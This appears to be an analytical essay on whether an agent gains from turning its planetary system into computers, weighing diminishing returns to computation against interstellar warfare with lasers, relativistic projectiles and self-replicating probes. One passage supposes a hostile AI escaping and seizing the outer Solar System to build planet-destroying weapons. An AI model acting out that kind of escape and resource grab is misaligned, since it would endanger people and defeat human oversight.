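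The hierarchy doesn't speed up the fastest modules. For its parts to exchange signals within a nanosecond, a module can be only centimetres across. To do so within a femtosecond, a millionth of that time, it can be only about a tenth of a micrometre across. An agent could build its fastest possible serial thinker from a small part of one asteroid. Converting the rest of the planetary system would add more such thinkers working in parallel, but wouldn't make any of them faster.

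## What extra computation adds to a defender's strength

Extra processors make a defender safer only if its problems get easier when more processors work on them. Many problems get easier only very slowly as processors are added. Consider two machines in which every operation erases one bit. The first performs $10^{30}$ operations a second, which at 394 K takes at least 4 gigawatts, roughly the output of a few large power stations. The second performs $10^{47}$ operations a second and uses the Sun's entire output. It is $10^{17}$ times as fast, but on some problems it does only slightly better.

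### Exhaustive search

For some problems, nobody knows a better method than trying every possibility. A lock with a code of $n$ binary digits (bits) has $2^n$ combinations, so each extra bit doubles the work, and doubling a machine's speed lets it open locks only one bit longer in the same time. Since $\log_2 10^{17}$ is about 56, the Sun-powered machine can open locks with codes about 56 bits longer than the first machine can in the same time. Under the fourth-root rule for a shell around one star, an agent needs 16 times the mass to gain one bit.

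Planning by brute force has the same weakness. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so searching one move further ahead multiplies the number of lines of play by 35. A machine $10^{17}$ times faster can search 11 moves further, counting both sides' moves. Good chess programs search much further than that because they discard bad lines early, but the number of lines still grows exponentially with depth.

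Economists usually say that returns diminish when each extra unit adds less than the one before, but *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) uses the term only when the total grows more slowly than every root of the input. A logarithm meets this test, but the fourth-root growth of computation with mass doesn't. Vallstrom draws the line there because an agent can make up for a root with a feasible amount of extra work. He proves that if a function grows more slowly than every root, then so does any fixed power of it, and no feasible amount of repetition helps.

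Vallstrom also considers repeated attempts. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is one half, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 99.9%, and an eleventh attempt adds only 0.05 percentage points. Vallstrom calls these returns logarithmic, but they diminish faster than that. The formula applies to distant colonies as well as processors, so it doesn't favour either.

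Vallstrom also cites findings that human well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income and that research keeps getting less productive. He suggests that old civilisations may have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies, which would explain why astronomers see no sign of them. This offers a worried defender only limited reassurance, because most of his evidence concerns people's lives and his argument relies on evolution making old societies cooperative, which an agent that fears a rival doubts.

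### Encryption

Slow returns to search help anyone who has to keep a secret. An agent with distant copies needs to send them orders and warnings that a rival can neither read nor forge. It can use a symmetric cipher, which scrambles messages with a secret key that both ends hold. Adding one bit to the key requires almost no extra computation from the user and doubles the work of an attacker who has to try every key.

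Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, calculates how well physical limits protect a 256-bit key. If an attacker used all the light the Sun will emit in its remaining 5 billion years to power an ordinary, irreversible computer at 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic background, the chance of finding the key would be less than 3 in 100 billion.

Quantum computers do better. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, finds an $n$-bit key in about $2^{n/2}$ steps, and because those steps are reversible, the Landauer limit hardly restricts it. Riedinger derives a separate limit,

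$$W \geq \sqrt{2^n P_s - 1}\;\frac{\hbar}{t},$$

where $W$ is the energy the search needs, $P_s$ its chance of success and $t$ the time it takes. With a fixed time, doubling the energy now gains two bits instead of one. A hypothetical quantum data centre drawing 65 megawatts could find a 256-bit key in under a tenth of a second. But a quantum computer running on the whole Sun would need at least several years for 512 bits, and 667 bits would restore the original level of safety. With 872 bits, an attacker that turned all the ordinary and dark matter within the cosmic horizon into energy, and searched for 100 trillion years, would have less than one chance in a trillion. A key of that length takes up as much memory as 109 letters of text.

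These figures assume that the attacker has to search through keys. They would not hold if the attacker found a mathematical shortcut through the cipher, stole a key or exploited a leak from the hardware, and a very intelligent rival might find a shortcut the defender has missed. A one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once, removes the danger of a mathematical shortcut because no amount of computation can break it. The copies would have to take their pads with them when they leave, but at Lloyd's density of one bit per atomic nucleus, a kilogram of memory could encrypt a billion bits a second for about 300 million years.

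Other methods do depend on the enemy's resources. *Key Agreement and Oblivious Transfer from Free-Energy Limitations* (2022) proposes secrecy schemes that rely only on a limit to the usable energy an adversary can get, since erasing a long string of bits unavoidably uses energy. They would be a poor choice against a rival that might have a galaxy's energy available.

Encryption also limits what the defender can learn by spying. If the rival uses long keys and a sound cipher, the defender won't be able to read the rival's messages even after converting every planet into processors.

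### Forecasting

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error at the start is $\varepsilon_0$, after time $t$ it is about $\varepsilon_0 e^{t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the Lyapunov time, in which errors grow by a factor of about 2.7. A forecast that can tolerate an error of $\Delta$ is therefore good for

$$t = \tau \ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}.$$

*Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) puts the Solar System's Lyapunov time at about 5 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to only 150 metres in 10 million years, but to 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, in 100 million. Extending the forecast from 100 to 200 million years would require knowing the starting position to within 1.5 nanometres, the width of several atoms. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) concludes that better accuracy "brings very little"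 because the length of a reliable forecast grows only logarithmically with accuracy. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that meaningful prediction usually ends after two or three Lyapunov times.

The planets change so slowly that this limit would hardly affect a war lasting a few thousand years. Industry, weather and fighting change much faster. For a system with a Lyapunov time of one day, starting data $10^{17}$ times more accurate would extend the forecast by 39 days. Forecasting such a system across a 4-year light delay would require data about $10^{634}$ times more accurate, while the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms.

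More processors can't recover digits that no instrument measured, although carrying extra digits through a calculation takes little extra computation. More telescopes would often improve a forecast more than more processors would, but converting all available matter into computers leaves none for telescopes.

### News that hasn't arrived

No computation can recover what a rival 4 light-years away has done in the last 4 years. An intelligent defender can make good guesses, especially if the rival behaves predictably. But a rival that expects this can make some of its choices at random. If it settles its plan with 20 coin tosses, the defender has about one chance in a million of guessing them all, however large its computer. Even a perfect model of the rival's mind wouldn't improve those odds, since the rival doesn't know beforehand how the coins will land.

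With enough computation, the defender could work out a separate answer to each of the million plans and wait to see which one it needs. Doubling the computing power then doubles the number of answers, which covers exactly one more coin toss.

### Lost positions

Some positions are lost however well the player plays them. Being a rook down can be enough in chess, and the board game Hex is a clearer example. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The mathematician John Nash proved that the player who moves first can always force a win, so the second player cannot beat a perfect opponent, however much computation they have.

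A planet can also be in a lost position. If a heavy object will hit the agent's only site in an hour and the agent has nothing that can stop it, another billion years' worth of planning would make no difference. Anything that could save the agent would have to be in place already.

### Evidence from language models

Experiments with existing AI systems show how computation affects performance. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power law as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), training data and computation. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this relation made both progress predictable and diminishing returns explicit, since each further unit of any of the three lowers the loss by less. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised the estimates and the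 advice on how to divide computation between larger models and more data.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that, under Hoffmann's law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training computation. The error rate is then proportional to $C^{-0.154}$, where $C$ is the computation, so doubling the computation removes only about 10% of the errors. Nobody has any evidence that the law continues for another 17 powers of ten in computation, but if it did, the error rate would fall by a factor of about 400.

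More recent work looks at inference, the computation a model does when it answers a question. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures performance on simple problems such as addition and matching brackets. Larger models solve harder problems, but each added parameter helps less than the one before, and their correct solutions aren't systematically shorter. Fogelson and colleagues report that when a model can make repeated attempts, performance usually rises predictably over a substantial range and then flattens out.

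METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared the returns to spending on AI systems and on people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six models up to \$10,000 a run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers have competed since 2024. Human work on it costs very roughly \$2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, and METR estimated that people became the better investment once spending passed a threshold of at most \$3,300. The volunteers had already made training more than twenty times faster, so the easy improvements were gone, much as they would be for an old civilisation's weapon designers.

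### Computation against an opponent

None of these tests involves an opponent, and a defender has one. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, a two-player game, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The models learned by AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network trains by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before choosing one. The networks ranged from a single neuron to 8 layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play each other in about 700 million games, with each side moving first equally often. He rated them on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other, and set perfect play at zero.

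With very little computation the models play at random. Once they start to improve, they gain about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training computation, until they play perfectly and gain nothing more. On the rising part of the curve, a player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two games in three. (Strictly, 500 points per tenfold increase implies 70% for a doubling and 95% for a factor of ten.)

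Jones notices that the same odds arise in a simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time. Perhaps a Hex player in effect has a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, and whoever finds the better strategy wins. Jones calls the match serendipity until someone finds it in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, so at least the smooth improvement is not unique to Hex.

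If war between two agents followed this ratio, holding matter back would have only a modest effect. An agent that put half its matter into a shell and left the rest unconverted would have 84% of the computation of an otherwise equal rival that converted everything, and would win 46% of the time instead of 50%.

Jones also found that training before a game can replace search during it. Ten times as much training computation cuts the search computation needed by a factor of about 15, until the player hardly searches at all. He had expected search to need much less computation than training, since search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare for all of them. A defender with thousands of years before an attack could do most of its computation in advance and need little computing power during the attack.

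In Hex, each step up in board size multiplies the least computation needed for perfect play by about 7. If that continued, $10^{17}$ times the computation would take a player from perfect play on a 9×9 board to perfect play on about a 29×29 one. A war across a planetary system is presumably more like the larger board, so two superintelligences might keep gaining strength from added computation for as long as they exist. But Hex players start almost equal, see the whole board and learn of every move at once, whereas interstellar rivals would do none of these things.

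### The case for keeping up

The best argument for full conversion is that every limit described so far also applies to the rival. A defender only needs to do better than its enemy, not foresee the far future or play perfectly. Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers", which include strategy, hacking and technology research, are also relative. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, they count as superpowers only if they greatly exceed what all the other agents around can do together.

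A small advantage can also decide a long war, so if the winner takes everything, a small lead can be worth nearly as much as a large one. A side that wins 55% of independent battles has an 84% chance of winning most of 101 battles and a better than 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001.

Logarithmic returns do not necessarily let the weaker side catch up, either. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued that because returns to computation diminish, even developers who expand their models exponentially faster than others will end up with little advantage. A year later, with Fogelson and Brown, they showed that this depends on how success is measured. The gap closes if the measure has a maximum. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a supercomputer is no better for that purpose. If the measure grows smoothly without a maximum,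 the gap closes only if that growth is slower than $\log \log C$, where $C$ is the amount of computation. Search depth grows faster than this, as $\log C$. If one agent's computation doubles every year and another's every two years, the first can search 10 bits further after 20 years and 20 bits further after 40.

Finally, a rival may outgrow a defender that leaves resources unused. Suppose a friendly AI protects people on Earth, but the armies, companies or governments in charge of it have no wish to settle space. A hostile AI that escaped would have the rest of the Solar System to itself, and could build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth or steer a large asteroid into the planet. If resources can decide the war, the defender must control enough of them to beat any weapon that someone could build from the rest. It must also invent enough to beat any weapon based on technology it has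 not invented. An agent that accepts this argument has to expand into space, even if it wants nothing there.

Early on, an AI on Earth may be able to destroy a giant laser in space with a projectile that takes few resources to make, since such a thin structure would probably be easy to wreck. This defence is less likely to work once the hostile AI has spread through the outer Solar System and has far more material than the Earth contains.

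The argument for expansion seems to me to justify controlling more resources, but not favouring processors over other uses. A Dyson swarm would have two billion times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth. Used for exhaustive search, that extra power would let a defender handle problems 31 bits larger, while a laser could deliver two billion times the energy. A defender that must match every possible weapon will need many things besides computers.

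An agent that fears being outgrown also has more reason to build ships than processors. Vallstrom points out that colonisation can't stay exponential, because every colony takes up room and new colonists have to travel further and further. At a constant speed, the volume an agent occupies grows with the cube of time. If two agents expand at the same speed and one starts 1,000 years earlier, it holds 37% more space after 10,000 years but only 3% more after 100,000. Converting the home system's last planet into computers gives no lasting advantage, but faster ships do, since an agent that expands twice as fast holds eight times the volume.

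The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence has to bring a similarly large gain in power. Human brains are only somewhat larger than those of earlier apes, yet that increase gave humans control of the planet, while the much larger growth in brains before it had no such effect. Davis says a superintelligence might be to people as a person is to a mouse, but it might also be as an elephant is to a mouse. The history of brain growth shows that the power gained from extra intelligence can be very uneven, so a defender has no guarantee that its next increase will make it much stronger.

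### The length of a task

Measured by how long a task an AI system can complete, returns to computation look much better. Suppose that a task has many steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins everything. The longest task that the system completes with probability $s$ then has

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. A system that gets 99% of steps right completes 69 steps half the time. At 99.9% it completes 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the task ten times longer.

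Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, and the benefit of size didn't seem to diminish, although the researchers had at most four sizes from any one family and chose not to fit a law. They also found that the simple formula overestimates models that answer without reasoning first, because these models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned first didn't have this problem.

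METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of this type, is the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of METR's hardest tasks. By May 2026, the longest time horizon had reached at least 16 hours.

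This rise came from better algorithms as well as more computation. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to separate the two by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training method hardly changed. Time horizon still rose roughly as a power of training computation over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They estimate that better algorithms are equivalent to a 3.5-fold increase in computation every year. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, that comes to a factor of about 40.

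An agent can improve its algorithms without taking a planet apart, so it matters a great deal whether its gains come from better algorithms or more computation. Whitfill and colleagues assume that finding better algorithms depends on computation for experiments, in which case hardware contributes to both kinds of gain. METR's investigation of the AI company Anthropic suggests another route to faster progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computation wasn't the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The public can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered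 most useful.

Such a feedback loop is a serious reason to build computers early, since intelligence that improves itself gains more from added computation than a fixed program would. It is a weaker reason to convert the last ton of a planetary system, because an agent old enough to have taken planets apart may well have found most of the good algorithms already, leaving only the slow gains from more hardware.

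METR's chart also has limits as a measure of strength in war. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that none of the chart's tasks involve competing or coordinating with other agents, and that few punish mistakes. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that much of the recent gain probably comes from tools such as code interpreters and checking programs, and that succeeding half the time is not evidence of reliability. Defences usually need high reliability, and requiring it greatly shortens the tasks a system can complete. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In the formula above, a system that gets 99.9% of steps right can complete 693 steps half the time, but only 10 if it must succeed 99% of the time.

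### Which problems still reward more computation

A realistic choice for an agent considering full conversion is whether to stop at an Earth-mass shell or use all the planets. Using all the planets takes 450 times the matter and gives about 4.6 times the computation. The table applies the rules above to that step.

| Problem | Gain from 4.6 times the computation |
|---|---|
| Trying every key | 2.2 more bits |
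| Looking ahead with 35 options a move | Less than half a move |
| Forecasting with a Lyapunov time of one day | At most 1.5 days, and only with better measurements |
| Guessing a rival's random choices | None |
| Playing a lost position | None |
| Avoiding errors, by Hoffmann's law | 21% fewer errors |
| Outplaying an equal rival, by Jones's ratio | Wins 82% of the time instead of 50% |
| Doing many independent jobs | 4.6 times as many |

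Only the last two rows show much benefit. The gain against an equal rival is large, and it would justify a lot of computing if the defender knew that its rival was about equal, that the war would be a contest of planning, and that the rival wouldn't expand its own computer too. If the rival has a thousand times as much computation, the same step raises the chance of winning only from 0.1% to 0.5%.

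Independent jobs include tracking debris, testing shield materials, simulating weapon designs and checking the agent's own software for faults. Each added processor contributes fully as long as useful jobs remain, but sometimes they run out early. A machine doing $10^{30}$ operations a second could devote $10^{19}$ a second to each of a hundred billion stars, and would probably finish analysing everything its telescopes can see long before it ran short of processors. Design jobs don't run out early, because the number of possible machines is practically endless and a better one is always at least slightly useful.

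Design work also doesn't need to be fast if the agent has time. An Earth-mass shell can do in 4.6 years what a shell made from all the planets does in one year, provided that no attack comes first. Once the agent has found a good design or trained a good strategy, it can store the result in a small amount of memory and send a copy to every site it owns.

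## What a distant rival could do to concentrated and to scattered targets

Whether a defender survives long enough to carry out its plan depends on what a rival can send across the distance between them and how early the defender finds out. In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked how a war would go between the Milky Way and Andromeda if each were run by a single civilisation with nothing useful left to invent. Rob Wiblin, of the podcast 80,000 Hours, retold his analysis in 2026. Both conclude that such a war is defence-dominant, meaning that a prepared defender needs far fewer resources to stop an attack than the attacker needs to make it.

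In Millidge's setting, the ideal defender takes its stars apart instead of surrounding them with computers. It divides the hydrogen among billions of habitats and keeps them moving on random orbits. But this setting favours the defender, because information takes 2.5 million years to cross it. An agent with one planetary system may have a rival 4.2 light-years away, so the calculations should cover both distances.

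### Beams

Nothing can outrun a laser beam with news of it, so the first sign of the attack is the damage. Beams are also an efficient way to send energy, because the space between galaxies is almost empty. Millidge imagines the collectors around a great many stars pouring $10^{35}$ watts, the output of about 260 million Suns, onto a spot a few hundred kilometres wide. Taking the Earth apart needs roughly $10^{32}$ joules, so this would take a millisecond. (Millidge gives ten microseconds and Wiblin "a few microseconds", though the slip would make no difference to anyone on the Earth.)

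The main dispute is over whether anyone could focus light that tightly. A beam spreads as it travels because light is a wave. At wavelength $\lambda$ and distance $L$, a laser of width $D$ makes a spot of size

$$s = 1.22\,\frac{\lambda L}{D}.$$

With infrared light of 1 micrometre, making a 300-kilometre spot at Andromeda's distance takes a laser about $10^{11}$ metres wide, or 0.64 AU. None of the published figures is close to this. Millidge expects a width of thousands of kilometres to be enough, which is too small by a factor of 10,000 or more. (He gets the matching sum right for telescopes, where he says that picking out a 1-kilometre feature in Andromeda requires an instrument about 100 AU wide.)

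An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, identifies the mistake but overcorrects. It says the laser must be $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ metres wide in one place and 100 to 1,000 AU in another, but a laser 100 AU wide would make a spot only 2 kilometres across. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) also overestimates how much a beam spreads. It calculates that a laser 1 kilometre wide would make a spot 3 light-years across at Andromeda's distance, and concludes that beams can't work between galaxies. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula gives a spot about 190 AU across, which is 1,000 times narrower and would make the light a million times more intense.

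A laser 0.64 AU wide is within reach of an agent that can surround a star. A solid disc of that width has about a thirty-sixth of the area of a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and at the same thickness it would have a little over twice the Moon's mass. The hard part is keeping its emitters in step to within a fraction of a micrometre across a hundred million kilometres. Arrays around different stars wouldn't need to be in step with each other, because their spots can overlap. This also answers the critic's objection that no signal could synchronise a galaxy-wide laser during a battle. If the target is a star whose path is predictable for millions of years, the attacker has plenty of time to set a schedule.

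The optics also matter less than this argument suggests. If Millidge's civilisation built lasers only 10,000 kilometres wide, the spot would have a radius of about 2.9 million kilometres. Nearly all the light would miss the Earth, but $10^{35}$ watts would still take the planet apart in about eight minutes.

Focusing a laser between neighbouring stars is easy. A laser 160 kilometres wide could produce a 300-kilometre spot at 4.2 light-years, though one that handled a star's whole output would need to be far wider to avoid melting. The rival has less power available, perhaps the output of one Sun-like star, but that would be enough to ruin a converted planetary system. Heating a kilogram of hardware by about 1,000 degrees takes roughly a million joules, and no ordinary processor would survive it. The half of an Earth-mass shell facing the rival at any time has a mass of $3 \times 10^{24}$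 kilograms. A beam with the Sun's power could destroy that half in a little over two hours if no energy were wasted, and the other half would orbit into the beam within six months. A coating that reflected 99% of the laser light would extend the two hours to nine days. The shell can't move out of the beam, because it has to surround its star to collect the light.

The critic is right to reject Millidge's suggestion that a defender could put its most important machines behind the giant black hole at the centre of its galaxy, where the beam would vanish into the hole or bend around it. Light that passes just outside a black hole bends inwards and crosses behind it, so places directly behind can get more light than they would without the hole.

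### Trading information for energy

A beam can't change course, so the rival has to aim it at where the target will be when it arrives. A rival 4.2 light-years away has to aim using a sighting that will be 8.4 years old by then. If a free-floating target makes an unpredicted speed change of 1 metre per second during that time, it can end up as much as 265,000 kilometres from where the rival expected it, about two thirds of the distance to the Moon. A target in orbit can drift about three times as far, but only along its orbit, which makes it easier to search for. For a rival in Andromeda, the delay is 5 million years, and the same speed change can move a free-floating target as much as about 1,050 AU from its expected position.

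Sandberg, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, says that in general the less an attacker knows about an enemy, the more energy it takes to defeat them. An attacker who knows exactly what the enemy believes can win them over with a letter. One who knows a little less needs a well-aimed laser, then a burst of machine-gun fire, and one who knows hardly anything has to blow up the whole neighbourhood. He calculates that lasers on a Dyson sphere could boil planets many light-years away, but he thinks freely manoeuvring spacecraft would be almost impossible to hit. If the attacker widened the beam to cover the whole planetary system, the people there would only see a bright new star. Arithmetic supports this, since the Sun's output spread over a disc as wide as Neptune's orbit comes to 6 watts per square metre, less than half a percent of the sunlight at the Earth.

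But an attacker can burn the disc one patch at a time instead of lighting it all up at once. Suppose a habitat's walls weigh a ton per square metre and heating them by about 1,000 degrees destroys it. That takes a billion joules per square metre. The table gives the time an attacker needs to deliver that much energy to every part of a disc, assuming it wastes none and doesn't know where in the disc anything is.

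| Radius of the disc | Power of one Sun | $10^{35}$ watts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 2 days | Under a millisecond |
| 30 AU (Neptune's orbit) | 5 years | 0.6 seconds |
| 1,000 AU | 5,900 years | 12 minutes |
| 1 light-year | 23 million years | 33 days |
| 100 light-years | 230 billion years | 890 years |
| 50,000 light-years (the Milky Way) | Never, in practice | 220 million years |

Random movement is therefore weaker protection against a neighbour than it first appears. In about half a second, a beam with the Sun's power could burn the entire disc where the target with the 1-metre-per-second change might be. The target needs about 400 metres per second of unpredictable movement before the search takes the rival a day, and by then the rival may as well burn everything inside the Earth's orbit. Scattering machines among the planets delays their destruction by a few years, and scattering them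 over 1,000 AU delays it by thousands. These times are best cases for the attacker, since thicker walls lengthen them all in proportion, and during a five-year sweep the survivors could see where the beam had been and move into the burnt areas.

If the two sides are equal, the result in the Andromeda case is close to what Millidge expects. One pass over the Milky Way takes hundreds of millions of years, and the habitats will have mixed long before it ends.

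Scattering a civilisation's machines doesn't reduce their total waste heat, so the critic objects that it can't hide the civilisation. How easily a rival could track individual habitats, though, depends on its distance. If a billion habitats at room temperature shared the Sun's output, each would send roughly a thousand infrared photons a second through every square metre of a telescope 4.2 light-years away, enough for a rival there to count and track them. At Andromeda's distance, a square metre of telescope would catch one photon from each habitat about every 12 years. A civilisation there could build telescopes large enough to make up for that, but the heat would show only where each habitat was about 2.5 million years earlier.

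### Relativistic projectiles

A relativistic projectile destroys its target by hitting it at a large fraction of the speed of light, and it needs no explosive. It arrives later than the light from its own launch. At a fraction $\beta$ of light speed, over a distance of $d$ light-years, the defender gets a warning of

$$t = d\left(\frac{1}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

years, provided that it sees the launch. The energies in this table come from *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*.

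| Speed | Energy per kilogram | Warning from 4.2 light-years | Warning from Andromeda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.1 megatons of TNT | 38 years | 22.5 million years |
| 0.5c | 3.3 megatons | 4.2 years | 2.5 million years |
| 0.9c | 28 megatons | 5.6 months | 280,000 years |
| 0.99c | 131 megatons | 15 days | 25,000 years |
| 0.999c | 459 megatons | 37 hours | 2,500 years |

Millidge and Wiblin give 250,000 years for 0.9c, which is slightly low. The work on force projection adds that 25,000 years is short for a whole galaxy. A signal takes longer than that to cross one, so each region would have to defend itself.

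An agent that can use a star's full output needs little of it to launch a single projectile. Accelerating a thousand tons to 0.9c takes $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ joules, so at perfect efficiency the Sun's output could power about 3,000 such launches a second. Among the hazards of travelling that fast, Sandberg worries most about dust, because a grain hitting a vehicle near light speed explodes like a small nuclear bomb. At 0.9c, a one-milligram grain releases as much energy as 28 tons of TNT. Wiblin suggests that defenders scatter dust along the likely approaches.

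Unlike a beam, a projectile with sensors and a small engine can follow a moving target. If it detects from a light-year away that the target is 265,000 kilometres from its expected position, it needs only about 8 metres per second of sideways speed to correct its path. Guided projectiles are therefore the right weapon against scattered habitats. Unguided ones would be nearly useless, because even a trillion fragments spread evenly across the Milky Way's disc would arrive about 0.09 light-years apart and hit almost nothing.

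The defender's answer is to push the projectile aside. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an essay on using asteroids as weapons, explains why this favours defence: the attacker needs one exact path, while any other path suits the defender. How hard the push has to be depends on the width of the thing it protects. For a projectile at 0.9c and one light-month away:

- missing a habitat by 100 kilometres takes a push of 3 centimetres per second
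- missing the Earth takes about 2 metres per second
- missing a shell with the radius of the Earth's orbit takes about 50 kilometres per second.

Deflection protects small scattered targets very well but hardly protects a shell. A thin shell can survive some holes, though, while a solid machine like Sandberg's planet-sized Zeus would have to absorb the whole impact. An asteroid 12 kilometres across, moving at 0.9c, carries enough energy to break the Earth apart, and launching it would use at least a week of the Sun's output.

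The critic doubts that deflection takes little energy. In the critic's example, a million-ton projectile is one light-hour away at 0.9c, and the defender has 4,000 seconds to give it a sideways speed of 25 metres per second, which takes about $10^{20}$ joules. The defender would actually have only 400 seconds, because the light that reveals the projectile takes 3,600 seconds to arrive, so the push must be at least ten times harder. The energy estimate looks too high, though, because the pressure of light alone could supply the original push for roughly $10^{19}$ joules, and boiling material off the surface gives far more push per joule. Even $10^{20}$ joules is only about a millionth of the projectile's energy.

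The defender's chances depend most on when it first sees the projectile. A cold, dark projectile that radiates its heat backwards might go unnoticed for most of the trip, and a galaxy full of industry could hide the launch. If the defender misses the launch, the formula for warning time still applies, with $d$ now the distance at which it first spots the projectile. At 0.9c this gives 41 days from a light-year, less than three hours from a light-day and under seven minutes from a light-hour. The attacker can also send decoys, split each vehicle into many just before arrival and have the pieces swerve at random. Millidge expects the defender to keep its advantage, since the pieces carry limited fuel for swerving while lasers powered by a star can go on firing. That seems right over long distances. With a neighbour 4.2 light-years away and a few weeks' notice, the outcome depends on how many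 projectiles arrive at once, and an attacker able to send thousands a second will send many.

### Ships that have to stop

An invasion ship is the most expensive way to attack because it has to slow down at the far end. A rocket must carry the fuel for that, and for a ship at a fraction $\beta$ of light speed, with exhaust at speed $v_e$, the ratio of its mass before braking to its mass afterwards is

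$$\left(\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{c/2v_e}.$$

With exhaust at 5% of light speed, braking from 0.1c takes about 6 kilograms of fuel for every kilogram that arrives, and braking from 0.9c takes about 6 trillion. Wiblin's remark that the equipment for stopping is "basically the same amount again" therefore greatly understates what a fast fleet would need. The critic notes that a ship could instead brake with a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas in space and needs no fuel. With either method, the ship must still shed its kinetic energy. A thousand-ton ship that brakes from 0.1c over ten years gives off more than a trillion watts throughout, and either a rocket's exhaust or a sail's glow would reveal the ship to the defender.

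An invading fleet would have only what it brought, while the defender would have all its industry close at hand. Millidge and Wiblin expect invasions only late in a war, after beams and projectiles have wrecked the defender's sensors and lasers. A ship at 0.1c would take 42 years to travel between neighbouring stars, and a defender that saw the launch would have 38 years' notice. Invasion alone poses little threat to either a dense computer or a scattered fleet.

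### Self-replicating probes

A small probe can do much more harm than its mass suggests if it can build copies of itself from whatever it finds. Millidge treats such probes as the invaders' main hope. The writer on force projection considers them the only weapon able to sterilise a whole galaxy from another one, because they use the target's own matter and starlight to destroy it.

The calculation starts from the engineer Robert Freitas's design for a 10,000-ton probe that makes ten copies in 5,000 years. A million of these probes leave for Andromeda at 0.1c and arrive after 25 million years. After another 55,000 years of copying there are $10^{17}$ probes, far more than the number of stars in the galaxy. They need 2 to 10 million years to spread through it and destroy what they find, so the whole attack takes 27 to 35 million years. The defenders can see the probes coming, but they have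 to stop every one, because any that gets through can start copying itself again.

The probes may not work after such a journey. At the rate of cosmic-ray damage that the writer assumes, a memory of $10^{12}$ bits would suffer about $8 \times 10^{12}$ flipped bits on the way to Andromeda, or several per bit. But if the probe kept five copies of its memory, compared them once a day and settled differences by majority vote, the chance of even one wrong bit at the end would be less than one in 10,000. This assumes that the flips are independent and that the hardware that counts the votes keeps working for 25 million years, longer than anything people have built has lasted.

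Copying errors are the other worry. If one copy in 1,000 has a fault, only 37% of probes will be exact copies after 1,000 generations. A fault that disables the weapons but not the copying would spread, since such a probe uses no resources for fighting. The first $10^{17}$ probes take only 11 generations, so 99% of them would still be exact, and errors would become a problem later, during the long spread from star to star.

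*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists self-replicating machines among the things that could destroy a civilisation as large as a galaxy. In a reply, Lukas accepts that such machines are possible but doubts that they would destroy a galactic civilisation. Much depends on whether the defender has watched over its territory, because a probe needs spare matter and some years without interruption, and it could find both among the billions of dark comets in a planetary system.

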